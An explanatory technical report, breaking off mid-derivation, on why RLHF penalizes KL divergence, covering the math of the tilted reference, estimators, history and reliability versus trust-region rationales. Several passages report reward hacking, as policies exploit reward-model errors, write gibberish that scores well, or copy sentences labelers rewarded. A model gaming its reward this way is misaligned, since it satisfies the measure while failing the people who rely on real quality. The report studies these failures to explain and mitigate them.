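# Why RLHF penalizes KL divergence: three competing justifications

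## What the KL penalty is and what it makes a model aim for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments of sample responses, train a second network to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to write responses that this network scores highly. They usually also penalize the language model for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include this penalty.

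People who use the KL penalty give at least three reasons for it, and these reasons imply different settings. The reasons all rest on the same mathematics, which is short enough to work through in full.

### From demonstrations to a reward

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behavior to earn a numerical reward. In RL, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here, the policy is the language model in training, written π.

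*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict web text, and hired 40 contractors to demonstrate good answers and rank the model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts produced a model that responded in roughly the right manner. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

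Labelers compare responses because grading them is harder. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number. So the reward model has to recover a score from choices, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

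P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing through shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible.

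A reward of this kind has no natural zero, because adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. It does have a natural unit, since a difference in score is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. But Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have variance 1, which changes how strong any given penalty is relative to the reward.

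### The divergence

The policy enters the RL stage as a copy of the supervised model. A second copy stays frozen throughout and serves only to supply probabilities for comparison. This is the reference policy, π_ref. The KL divergence of the policy from it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. A divergence of 2 nats means the policy's responses are typically about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. People in the field call it a distance, but as Lambert points out, it isn't one. For one thing, swapping the two distributions changes its value.

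The KL penalty used here, called the "reverse" KL, penalizes novel responses heavily and lost variety rather lightly. It averages over the policy's samples, so a response adds a lot to the divergence if the policy often writes it and the reference policy almost never would. A response that the policy has stopped writing contributes nothing directly. Suppose the policy drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and keeps the other half in its original proportions. Every remaining response is then twice as probable as before, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Dropping 99 percent gives a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

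### The objective and its maximizer

The RL stage with the penalty in place maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over the policy's responses, and the whole expression over the training prompts. The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. This report calls the second term the reference penalty, to keep it apart from other devices that restrain training.

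What policy does this objective favor? The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix takes a few lines. Write the penalty as an average over the policy's own responses, so that both terms sit under one expectation:

J(π) = E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves

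E[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the quantity in the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the expression to minimize becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π* itself.

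Lambert, in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π* the reward-tilted reference, and "tilted reference" is the name used from here on. The recipe is to take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and renormalize. Several properties follow at once:

- Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities that they had under the reference policy.
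- A response to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.
- Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels against Z. The arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry score is therefore harmless.
- Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β means little without the scale of the reward beside it.

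The derivation also shows that any other policy scores below the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted reference. It assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a real network after finite training only approximates one.

All three camps accept this algebra. Ziegler and colleagues printed the formula in 2019. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) base their whole argument on it in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of this known result only "for completeness". The camps disagree about what the penalty is for, and therefore about whether the tilted reference is worth reaching.

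### Three responses

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, so the unnormalized weights are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these weights by their sum, 2.38, gives the third row of this table.

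| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL spent (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁸ | nearly 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 5 the reward barely changes the policy. At β = 0.1 the policy writes only C. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few responses. Korbak and colleagues stress that the unpenalized objective leads to this outcome even if the reward is perfectly accurate, because any probability left on a second-best response lowers the average reward.

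Given the comparisons that produced the reward, C's lead of 3 means that people would choose C over A at odds of about 20 to 1. The reference policy favored A over C by 14 to 1. Dividing 20 by 14 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of C, which is the ratio of 0.42 to 0.29 in the row for β = 1. The human odds and the reference policy's odds count equally only at this value of β.

At β = 1, leaving the reference policy unchanged scores 0.40 under this objective. Always writing C gets a reward of 3 minus a KL penalty of ln 20, or 2.996 nats, for a total of 0.004, so always giving the best response is worse than not training the model. The optimal policy scores 0.87.

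However small β becomes, the KL in this example never exceeds ln 20, because C had a 1 in 20 chance under the reference policy. Any particular real response is much less likely than that. If the reference policy gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability of about 1/e, then a particular response of 100 tokens has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a policy that always produces it has a KL of 100 nats. Ziegler and colleagues, whose policies wrote continuations of 24 tokens, aimed for 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. Those targets allow a strong shift away from the reference policy, but at 1/e per token they are less than half the 24 nats needed to always produce the same continuation.

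### Measuring it from samples

With three responses, the divergence is a sum of three terms. With a language model, the sum runs over infinitely many possible strings, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that we should not expect an efficient exact method for neural models. Training code estimates the divergence instead. The policy generates a response, both models compute the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the code adds up the differences in log probability. The average of these totals over many responses approaches the true divergence.

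The estimate is noisy when it uses few samples. At the β = 1 optimum, a sample of C gives 2.13 nats, a sample of B gives 0.13, and a sample of A gives −0.87. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.68, but 29 percent of single samples give a negative value, even though the divergence cannot be negative. In 2020 John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT work, proposed a now-popular remedy that adds π_ref/π − 1 to each value. The added term averages to zero, so the estimate stays correct on average, and the three values become 1.25, 0.01 and 0.52. Amini and colleagues show that this correction is not guaranteed to reduce noise and that the corrected estimate can have unbounded variance. Their own estimator computes the divergence exactly over the next token at each position, and its variance is never higher than that of the uncorrected estimate. When they tuned GPT-2 to write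 positive movie reviews, their estimator made training steadier and more often achieved the best reward available for a given divergence.

A subtler trouble arises when the estimate goes to work. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so that each response earned

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Other recipes put the estimate directly into the loss function, including GRPO, an RL algorithm now common in math and code training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out how each choice affects the direction of training. An accurate estimate of the divergence may not give an accurate estimate of its gradient. In the worst case, if the plain log ratio goes into the loss, its gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty then adds only noise, whatever the value of β. Schulman's version,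 which GRPO puts in the loss, does push the policy in a consistent direction, but not along the gradient of the true divergence.

Of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues compared, only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient, provided the responses came from the current policy. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, this combination was stable. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss led to instability at several values of β, and putting Schulman's version in the reward led to collapse. GRPO's combination was stable despite its bias, but the unbiased one produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

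So the tilted reference is the optimum of the objective as written, but a fair number of training runs that nominally include a reference penalty follow a somewhat different objective. Evidence about what "the KL penalty" does may therefore come from runs that didn't optimize the objective as written.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered, and 63 percent of its notes were in excessively repeated passages. The obvious fix was to use RL to reward the network for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps, and repeating motifs rather than individual notes.

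Jaques and colleagues constrained RL for two reasons. They warned that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and their own dozen or so rules clearly did not cover everything that makes a melody good. They also wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs, which earlier methods overwrote because they used the pretrained network only as a starting point. So they froze a copy of the pretrained network and maximized E[r]/c − KL(q‖p), where q is the new model and p is the frozen one. Up to an overall factor, this is the RLHF objective with c in place of β.

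A control run with the rules alone drifted far from the original network, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under that network, or about 0.026 per note, which is what random play would look like with 38 possible actions at each step. The penalized versions stayed closer to the data and still cut the excessive repetition to almost nothing, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's by a clear margin. A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, confirmed the worry about rewards. A model could score well by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N", or by producing an implausible chain of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to patch the reward by hand.

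Jaques and colleagues took the formalism from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Methods in that field use different priors. In one that they adapted, from Rawlik and colleagues, the prior was the policy from the previous iteration, which limits how much each update changes the policy but doesn't keep the final policy close to any fixed one. Jaques and colleagues instead used a fixed model trained on data. The formulas for the two choices look nearly identical, but much of the later disagreement comes from the difference between them.

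Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to large pretrained language models. They used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and replaced hand-written rules with a reward model fitted to human choices. The tasks were to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. They gave their reasons for the penalty in one three-part sentence.

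One part is that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, where entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Expanding the logarithm shows why:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which rewards varied output, with a term that rewards output to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues had tried the second term without the entropy term. The optimal policy was then deterministic, with one fixed choice at every step, so they had to reintroduce randomness by hand when generating melodies.

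The penalty also keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". The reward model, r, was trained on text from GPT-2 as it was before RL. If the policy wrote very different text, r would be scoring material it had not been trained to score.

The remaining part, which later accounts tend to omit, applies only to the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so they called it "an important part of the task definition". The penalty would be necessary even if the reward model judged cheerfulness perfectly, because the reward didn't cover coherence or relevance. This reason is close to the second of Jaques and colleagues' motives and is distinct from distrust of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues don't mention the speed of training here, and the same runs used PPO, an RL algorithm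 that separately limits each update.

The list has changed since. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the entropy bonus and the concern about unfamiliar outputs. It reasonably dropped the task definition, since its labelers judged whole summaries. Korbak and colleagues later remarked that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", at a time when nearly every RLHF project was using it. In 2025, Shah and colleagues listed language drift, overoptimization of the reward and the forgetting of earlier skills.

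There are three competing justifications for the penalty. The reliability rationale is that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned to judge, so a score of 3 for response C is still good evidence that C is a good response. The trust-region rationale is that the penalty limits how far or how fast training changes the policy, and the tilted reference is a by-product that no run needs to reach. The Bayesian rationale is that the tilted reference is the goal. The reference policy is a prior and the reward is evidence, and at β = 1 they together imply that response C should have a probability of 42 percent.

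## The case that it keeps answers where the reward model is reliable

The reward model's score of 3 for response C is a prediction of what people would choose, extrapolated from the comparisons it was trained on. Developers usually collect those comparisons on samples from early policies. RL then changes what the policy writes, so the reward model scores text unlike anything the labelers judged. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this mismatch reward shift. They describe a feedback loop in which the policy drifts to where the reward model is less reliable and optimization amplifies the errors there. The reference penalty limits the drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this explanation, introducing the penalty with a warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit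 the reward model's errors.

The policy can also drift toward responses that the reward model overrates, because RL makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not they are good. Suppose that people are indifferent between C and A, so C deserves a 0 and the reward model overrates it by 3. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality that it stands in for. From the reference policy to the optimum at β = 5, then 1, then 0.1, the average proxy reward rises from 0.40 to 0.53, 1.55 and 3.00. The average gold reward goes from 0.25 to 0.28, then 0.29, then almost zero, so choosing among the four policies by proxy reward would select the worst one. Overoptimization is the stretch in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, and in this example it begins when β drops to about 1.5.

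### Pushing a reward model until it fails

Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with real labelers. Their policies summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, under a penalty meant to preserve variety and keep the text similar to what the reward model was trained on. To find out how much they could optimize against a reward model before it became unreliable, they trained policies with different values of β against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts.

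Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Three of the policies trained against this reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The experiment covered distances up to 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary.

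Stiennon and colleagues blamed the reward model's limited capacity and its small, narrow set of comparisons. The reliability rationale depends on the second cause, but another of their results shows that selecting hard enough on an imperfect score causes the failure even without unfamiliar text. They tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. One of the scores was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE has no training data to stray from, and the supervised model wrote every summary. Quality still peaked and then declined as N grew, sooner than it did with the learned reward models.

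The rationale still holds in a slightly broader form, because even a fixed formula may track quality on one policy's text and not on another's. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on the supervised model's summaries, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. But at the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-N and RL summaries to be of similar quality, although the RL policies were farther from the supervised model in KL. If KL divergence measured unreliability directly, the RL summaries should have been worse.

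An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues helps to separate the penalty's two purposes. They trained a policy to write positive continuations of fiction, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy gave the same gibberish twice for one prompt, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When they added back only an entropy bonus, the continuations differed from each other but were still gibberish. The policy evidently needed a pull toward ordinary text as well as variety. The experiment doesn't show whether it needed that pull because the classifier was unreliable on unfamiliar text, since a sentiment classifier doesn't measure coherence even on familiar text.

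Staying near ordinary text also doesn't correct a bad reward. A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward while the training still favored natural language. Ziegler and colleagues describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write them, even when the original passage was innocuous.

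### Labeling again instead of staying close

Labelers can judge the new text that the reward model hasn't been trained on. Ziegler and colleagues tried this and called it online data collection. They kept sending samples from the current policy to labelers, and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. For comparison, they trained another policy that also used 60,000 labels, all on samples from the original model. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the online policy 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64 percent according to its results table. The table gives 65 percent for news articles. On the style tasks, which needed only 5,000 labels, online collection made no real difference.

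Under this rationale, we would expect this if summary quality is harder to extrapolate than cheerfulness, but the evidence is modest. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labelers is expensive. The online policies also mostly copied whole sentences from the source, a shortcut the labelers rewarded. The online runs kept the reference penalty, so they don't show that fresh labels can replace it.

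Online collection was also hard to run, because a bug in any part of the system stopped everything and bad labels could enter the training data before anyone noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. Their final reward model was trained on about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model, including two with KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18.0 nats, so its reward model had been trained on labels for summaries from policies about as far from the reference policy.

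### How much the error can grow

The rationale needs a link between distance and error. Write e for the reward model's error on a response, meaning the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The change in average gold reward between the reference policy and the trained policy is then

(E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e])

The first bracket is the improvement that shows up during training. The second is the part of it that is illusory, and a bound on this part comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) states in full. It implies that, for any function f of the response,

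E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Choose f to be λ(e − E_ref[e]), where λ is any positive number. Assume also that the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with scale σ, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that the logarithm on the right is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by λ gives

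E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

This holds for every λ, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest, λ = √(2·KL)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and they add up to

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ√(2·KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward, and the same proof works for the error.

With σ = 1 and a KL of 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 4. This bound is loose. A lead of 4 on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1, so a very large apparent improvement could still be entirely error. Tightening the penalty lowers the bound slowly, since cutting the KL from 8 nats to 2 only halves it.

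The bound also doesn't explain why quality eventually falls. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation s, the tilted reference improves it by exactly s√(2·KL), so the guaranteed gold improvement is (s − σ)√(2·KL). This guarantee keeps growing with KL when σ is smaller than s and is never positive when σ is larger, so it doesn't rise and then fall in either case.

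Heavier tails can produce a peak. Mroueh shows that for sub-gamma distributions, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the KL. An improvement that grows with the square root of the KL, minus an error proportional to the KL, rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured such curves. If the tails are heavy enough, the logarithm in the formula is infinite for every λ, so even a tiny KL doesn't limit the average error.

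Tang and colleagues bound the error differently, starting from the text that the labelers judged. The average error under the policy is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient:

√(average over the training distribution of (policy probability / training probability)²)

The policy's average error equals the average over the training distribution when each response's error is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the product of two terms, one for the ratio and one for the error. In the three-response example, suppose the training data came from the reference policy. Overrating C by 3 then gives a root-mean-square error of 0.67. The coverage coefficient at the β = 1 optimum is 2.0, so the bound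 is 2.0 × 0.67 = 1.34, and the actual average error is 1.26.

This version makes the roles of reward model quality and coverage explicit, because a more accurate reward model allows a bigger shift from the reference policy. But its measure of distance, the coverage coefficient, is based on the chi-squared divergence, so a KL penalty controls it only indirectly. The chi-squared divergence penalizes responses that are rare under the reference policy far more heavily than KL does. For example, a policy that always writes a response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ has a KL of 100 nats but a coverage coefficient of e⁵⁰.

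### The penalty as a hedge against an adversary

The Donsker–Varadhan formula also supports a claim about the objective itself. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe training as a game. The policy commits to its probabilities, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount Δ from the reward of each response. The adversary has to respect a limit, which in the notation used here is

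E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

A negative Δ raises a reward, and the limit forces the adversary to offset cuts to some responses' rewards with increases to others. Substituting f = Δ/β into the Donsker–Varadhan formula shows that the adversary can take away at most β·KL on average, because the logarithm is at most zero. The adversary reaches this maximum by setting Δ = β log(π/π_ref), the amount that standard RLHF already subtracts from each response's reward. The penalized objective is therefore the policy's average reward in the worst case that the limit allows, and maximizing it gives the highest guaranteed average reward.

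In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary facing the optimal policy cuts C's reward by 2.13, cuts B's by 0.13, and raises A's by 0.87. All three responses then have a reward of 0.87, so the policy gains nothing by shifting probability among them. The optimal policy's score under the penalized objective is also 0.87. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 3 if the reward model's scores were right, but the adversary could cut this to 0.004.

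Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as a natural use for this result, but their experiments are on small decision problems, such as moving around a grid to collect a reward. As expected, stronger penalties gave robustness to stronger adversaries but lowered the value of the penalized objective.

The duality holds for any reward function, including a perfect one, so it can't show that real reward models make the errors it guards against. It does make the assumption behind the penalty precise. The adversary can cut the reward of a response with reference probability p by up to β log(1/p), which is about 3β for C and 100β for a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. The penalty therefore treats a response as potentially more overrated the less probable it is under the reference policy, regardless of how accurately the reward model scores that kind of response.

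*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection. In a sweep over β on Reddit summaries, larger values kept a 1-billion-parameter policy closer to the reference but also reduced its exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Its alternative suppresses only updates that depend on unreliable scores, and it reached a higher peak gold reward than any β in the sweep.

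Hedging against the wrong errors can be worse than not hedging. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) tested training against explicit adversaries that could change the rewards only within set limits. Maximizing the worst-case reward produced a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Minimizing worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same altered rewards, reached 1.43 without an explicit KL penalty. These adversaries differ from the one implicit in the KL penalty, so the results aren't direct evidence against the penalty, but they do show that a worst-case guarantee is not enough to recommend a method.

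### What the coefficient should depend on

The limit on the adversary depends on Δ only through Δ/β, so doubling β doubles every change the adversary can make. On this rationale, β represents how wrong, in units of reward, the developer thinks the reward model might be, and it should fall as reward models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Gains of that size would justify only gradual reductions in β.

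On this account, the coverage of the labeled data should matter as much as the reward model's accuracy. The supervised model is a sensible reference policy only to the extent that it resembles the source of the labeled text. If labelers later judge samples from a policy 20 nats away, the reward model becomes more trustworthy there, and the developer should lower β or measure KL from a different reference policy. How the policy reached a given distance shouldn't matter, so a run that stops early at 8 nats has the same error bound as one that a penalty holds there indefinitely.

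On the reliability rationale, β should be zero if the reward can't be fooled and covers everything the developer wants. The rewards in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks did not meet the second condition. Rewards based on checkable answers are a useful test of the rationale because they are harder to fool. If a reward meets both conditions, the rationale gives no reason to penalize a policy that always writes the single best response.

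## The case that it is a trust region

The trust-region rationale concerns an error that would remain even if the reward were perfect. An RL algorithm uses samples from the current policy to determine how to change it, and those samples are good evidence about the effects of a change only if the change is small.

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. These methods sample responses from the current policy, score them, and subtract the average score from each response's score to get its advantage. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

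In the three-response example, suppose that a batch of 20 samples from the reference policy contains 15 A's, 5 B's and no C. About 36 percent of batches would miss C. The average reward in this batch is 0.25, so A has an advantage of −0.25 and B has one of 0.75. To estimate how a new policy would do, the algorithm multiplies each sample's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which here comes to

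0.75 π(B) − 0.27 π(A)

The policy that maximizes this estimate always writes B, which earns a reward of 1, so no later batch can contain C and its reward of 3. A small step toward B would have done little harm, because the next batch would probably have included C. As long as C's probability stays near 0.05, the chance that ten batches in a row contain no C is less than 1 in 25,000.

Lowering the learning rate is only a partial fix. As *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a small change in a network's parameters can cause a large change in its behavior. A trust region instead limits how much the policy's probabilities change, usually measured by KL divergence.

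### TRPO, adaptive penalties and clipping

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much change is safe. Their method, TRPO, optimizes a surrogate L, which estimates how the new policy's actions would do in the situations that the old policy reaches. For a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The surrogate ignores the fact that a policy that changes an early word will face different situations later. At the old policy, L and the true expected reward have the same value and the same slope, so a sufficiently small step that improves one improves the other. To find out how small, they proved that

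reward(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here the KL is the largest over all situations, ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the proof, the two policies share their random numbers, so they choose the same action except with some small probability α. The surrogate already accounts for the first disagreement. Its error comes from runs with two or more disagreements, so it grows with α², which is at most the KL.

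At the old policy the right-hand side equals the current reward, so a new policy that maximizes it cannot do worse. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, which makes the steps tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the average KL per update, which they set at 0.01 nats for simulated robots. TRPO learned every task, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient learned the two easier ones but never got the hopping or walking robots to move forward. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the same bound to agents built on language models.

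The trust-region rationale does not involve doubt about the reward. Levine and Abbeel, two of the TRPO paper's coauthors, had earlier used a KL constraint to keep a policy where a learned model of a robot's dynamics was valid. That is the reliability rationale applied to a dynamics model instead of a reward model. Schulman and colleagues note in the TRPO paper that their own constraint has a different purpose.

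PPO was meant to be a simpler replacement for TRPO, which is complicated to implement. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of samples, but without a limit this often led to destructively large updates. They tried two kinds of step limit, which restrict how much the policy changes from a recent version.

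An adaptive KL penalty penalizes each update for moving the policy away from the one that produced the batch. The developer picks a target KL for each update. If the measured KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, the penalty coefficient halves, and if it is more than 1.5 times the target, the coefficient doubles. This adjustment is useful because a single coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one training run.

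The other is clipping, which became the standard form of PPO. Write ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat after that, so the action provides no further push. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum keeps the objective sensitive to mistakes: if an action with a positive advantage has become less likely, nothing clips the gradient that would restore it.

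When Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting the policy update on seven simulated robot tasks, having some limit mattered far more than which one they used. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.74 with the best adaptive penalty, and 0.72 with the best fixed penalty.

Clipping and the KL penalty are also more similar than they look. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty exactly reproduces the gradient of clipping if its coefficient varies from sample to sample. But Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, point out that clipping puts no hard bound on the KL of an update or on cumulative drift, since it only removes one sample's incentive to move further. Other samples can still change that sample's probability, because the same parameters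 determine all the probabilities. In language models, PPO usually clips each token separately. If all 100 tokens of a response reach a ratio of 1.2, the response becomes about 80 million times as likely without any token leaving the permitted range.

### Two things called a trust region

In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller raised β by up to 2 percent at a time when KL from the reference policy was above the target and lowered it when KL was below. Lambert, in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, traces this controller back to PPO's adaptive penalty. However, PPO's penalty measured KL from the policy that produced the latest batch, while the RLHF controller measures it from the frozen reference policy. People call both the reference penalty and PPO's step limit trust regions, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

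A reference penalty corresponds to a ball around the starting model. Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. The standard method for such problems is to maximize

E[r] − β (KL(π‖π_ref) − K)

with β, the Lagrange multiplier, chosen so that the solution just meets the limit. Since βK doesn't depend on the policy, this is the RLHF objective again. The multiplier gives the extra reward that a slightly larger ball would allow, per nat. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.68 nats gives β = 1, and relaxing it by 0.01 nats raises the best average reward by about 0.01. Once K exceeds ln 20, the ball includes the policy that always writes C, and β is zero.

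A step limit keeps each update within a region around the current policy, so the region moves as the policy changes. Clipping at 0.2 lets C's probability rise from 5 percent to 6 percent before it removes the incentive to raise it further. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the permitted range moves up too, and 16 updates at the limit would take C from 5 percent to 92 percent.

To see how the two restraints interact, put them in one objective. Let π_k be the policy after k updates, and let η be the coefficient of a second KL penalty, measured from π_k. The next policy maximizes

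E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − η KL(π‖π_k)

TRPO and PPO put the old policy first in their KL, but for small steps the order makes little difference. As in the derivation of the tilted reference, write everything under one expectation:

E[r + β log π_ref + η log π_k − (β + η) log π]

Dividing by β + η turns this into a negative KL divergence plus a constant, and the maximizer is

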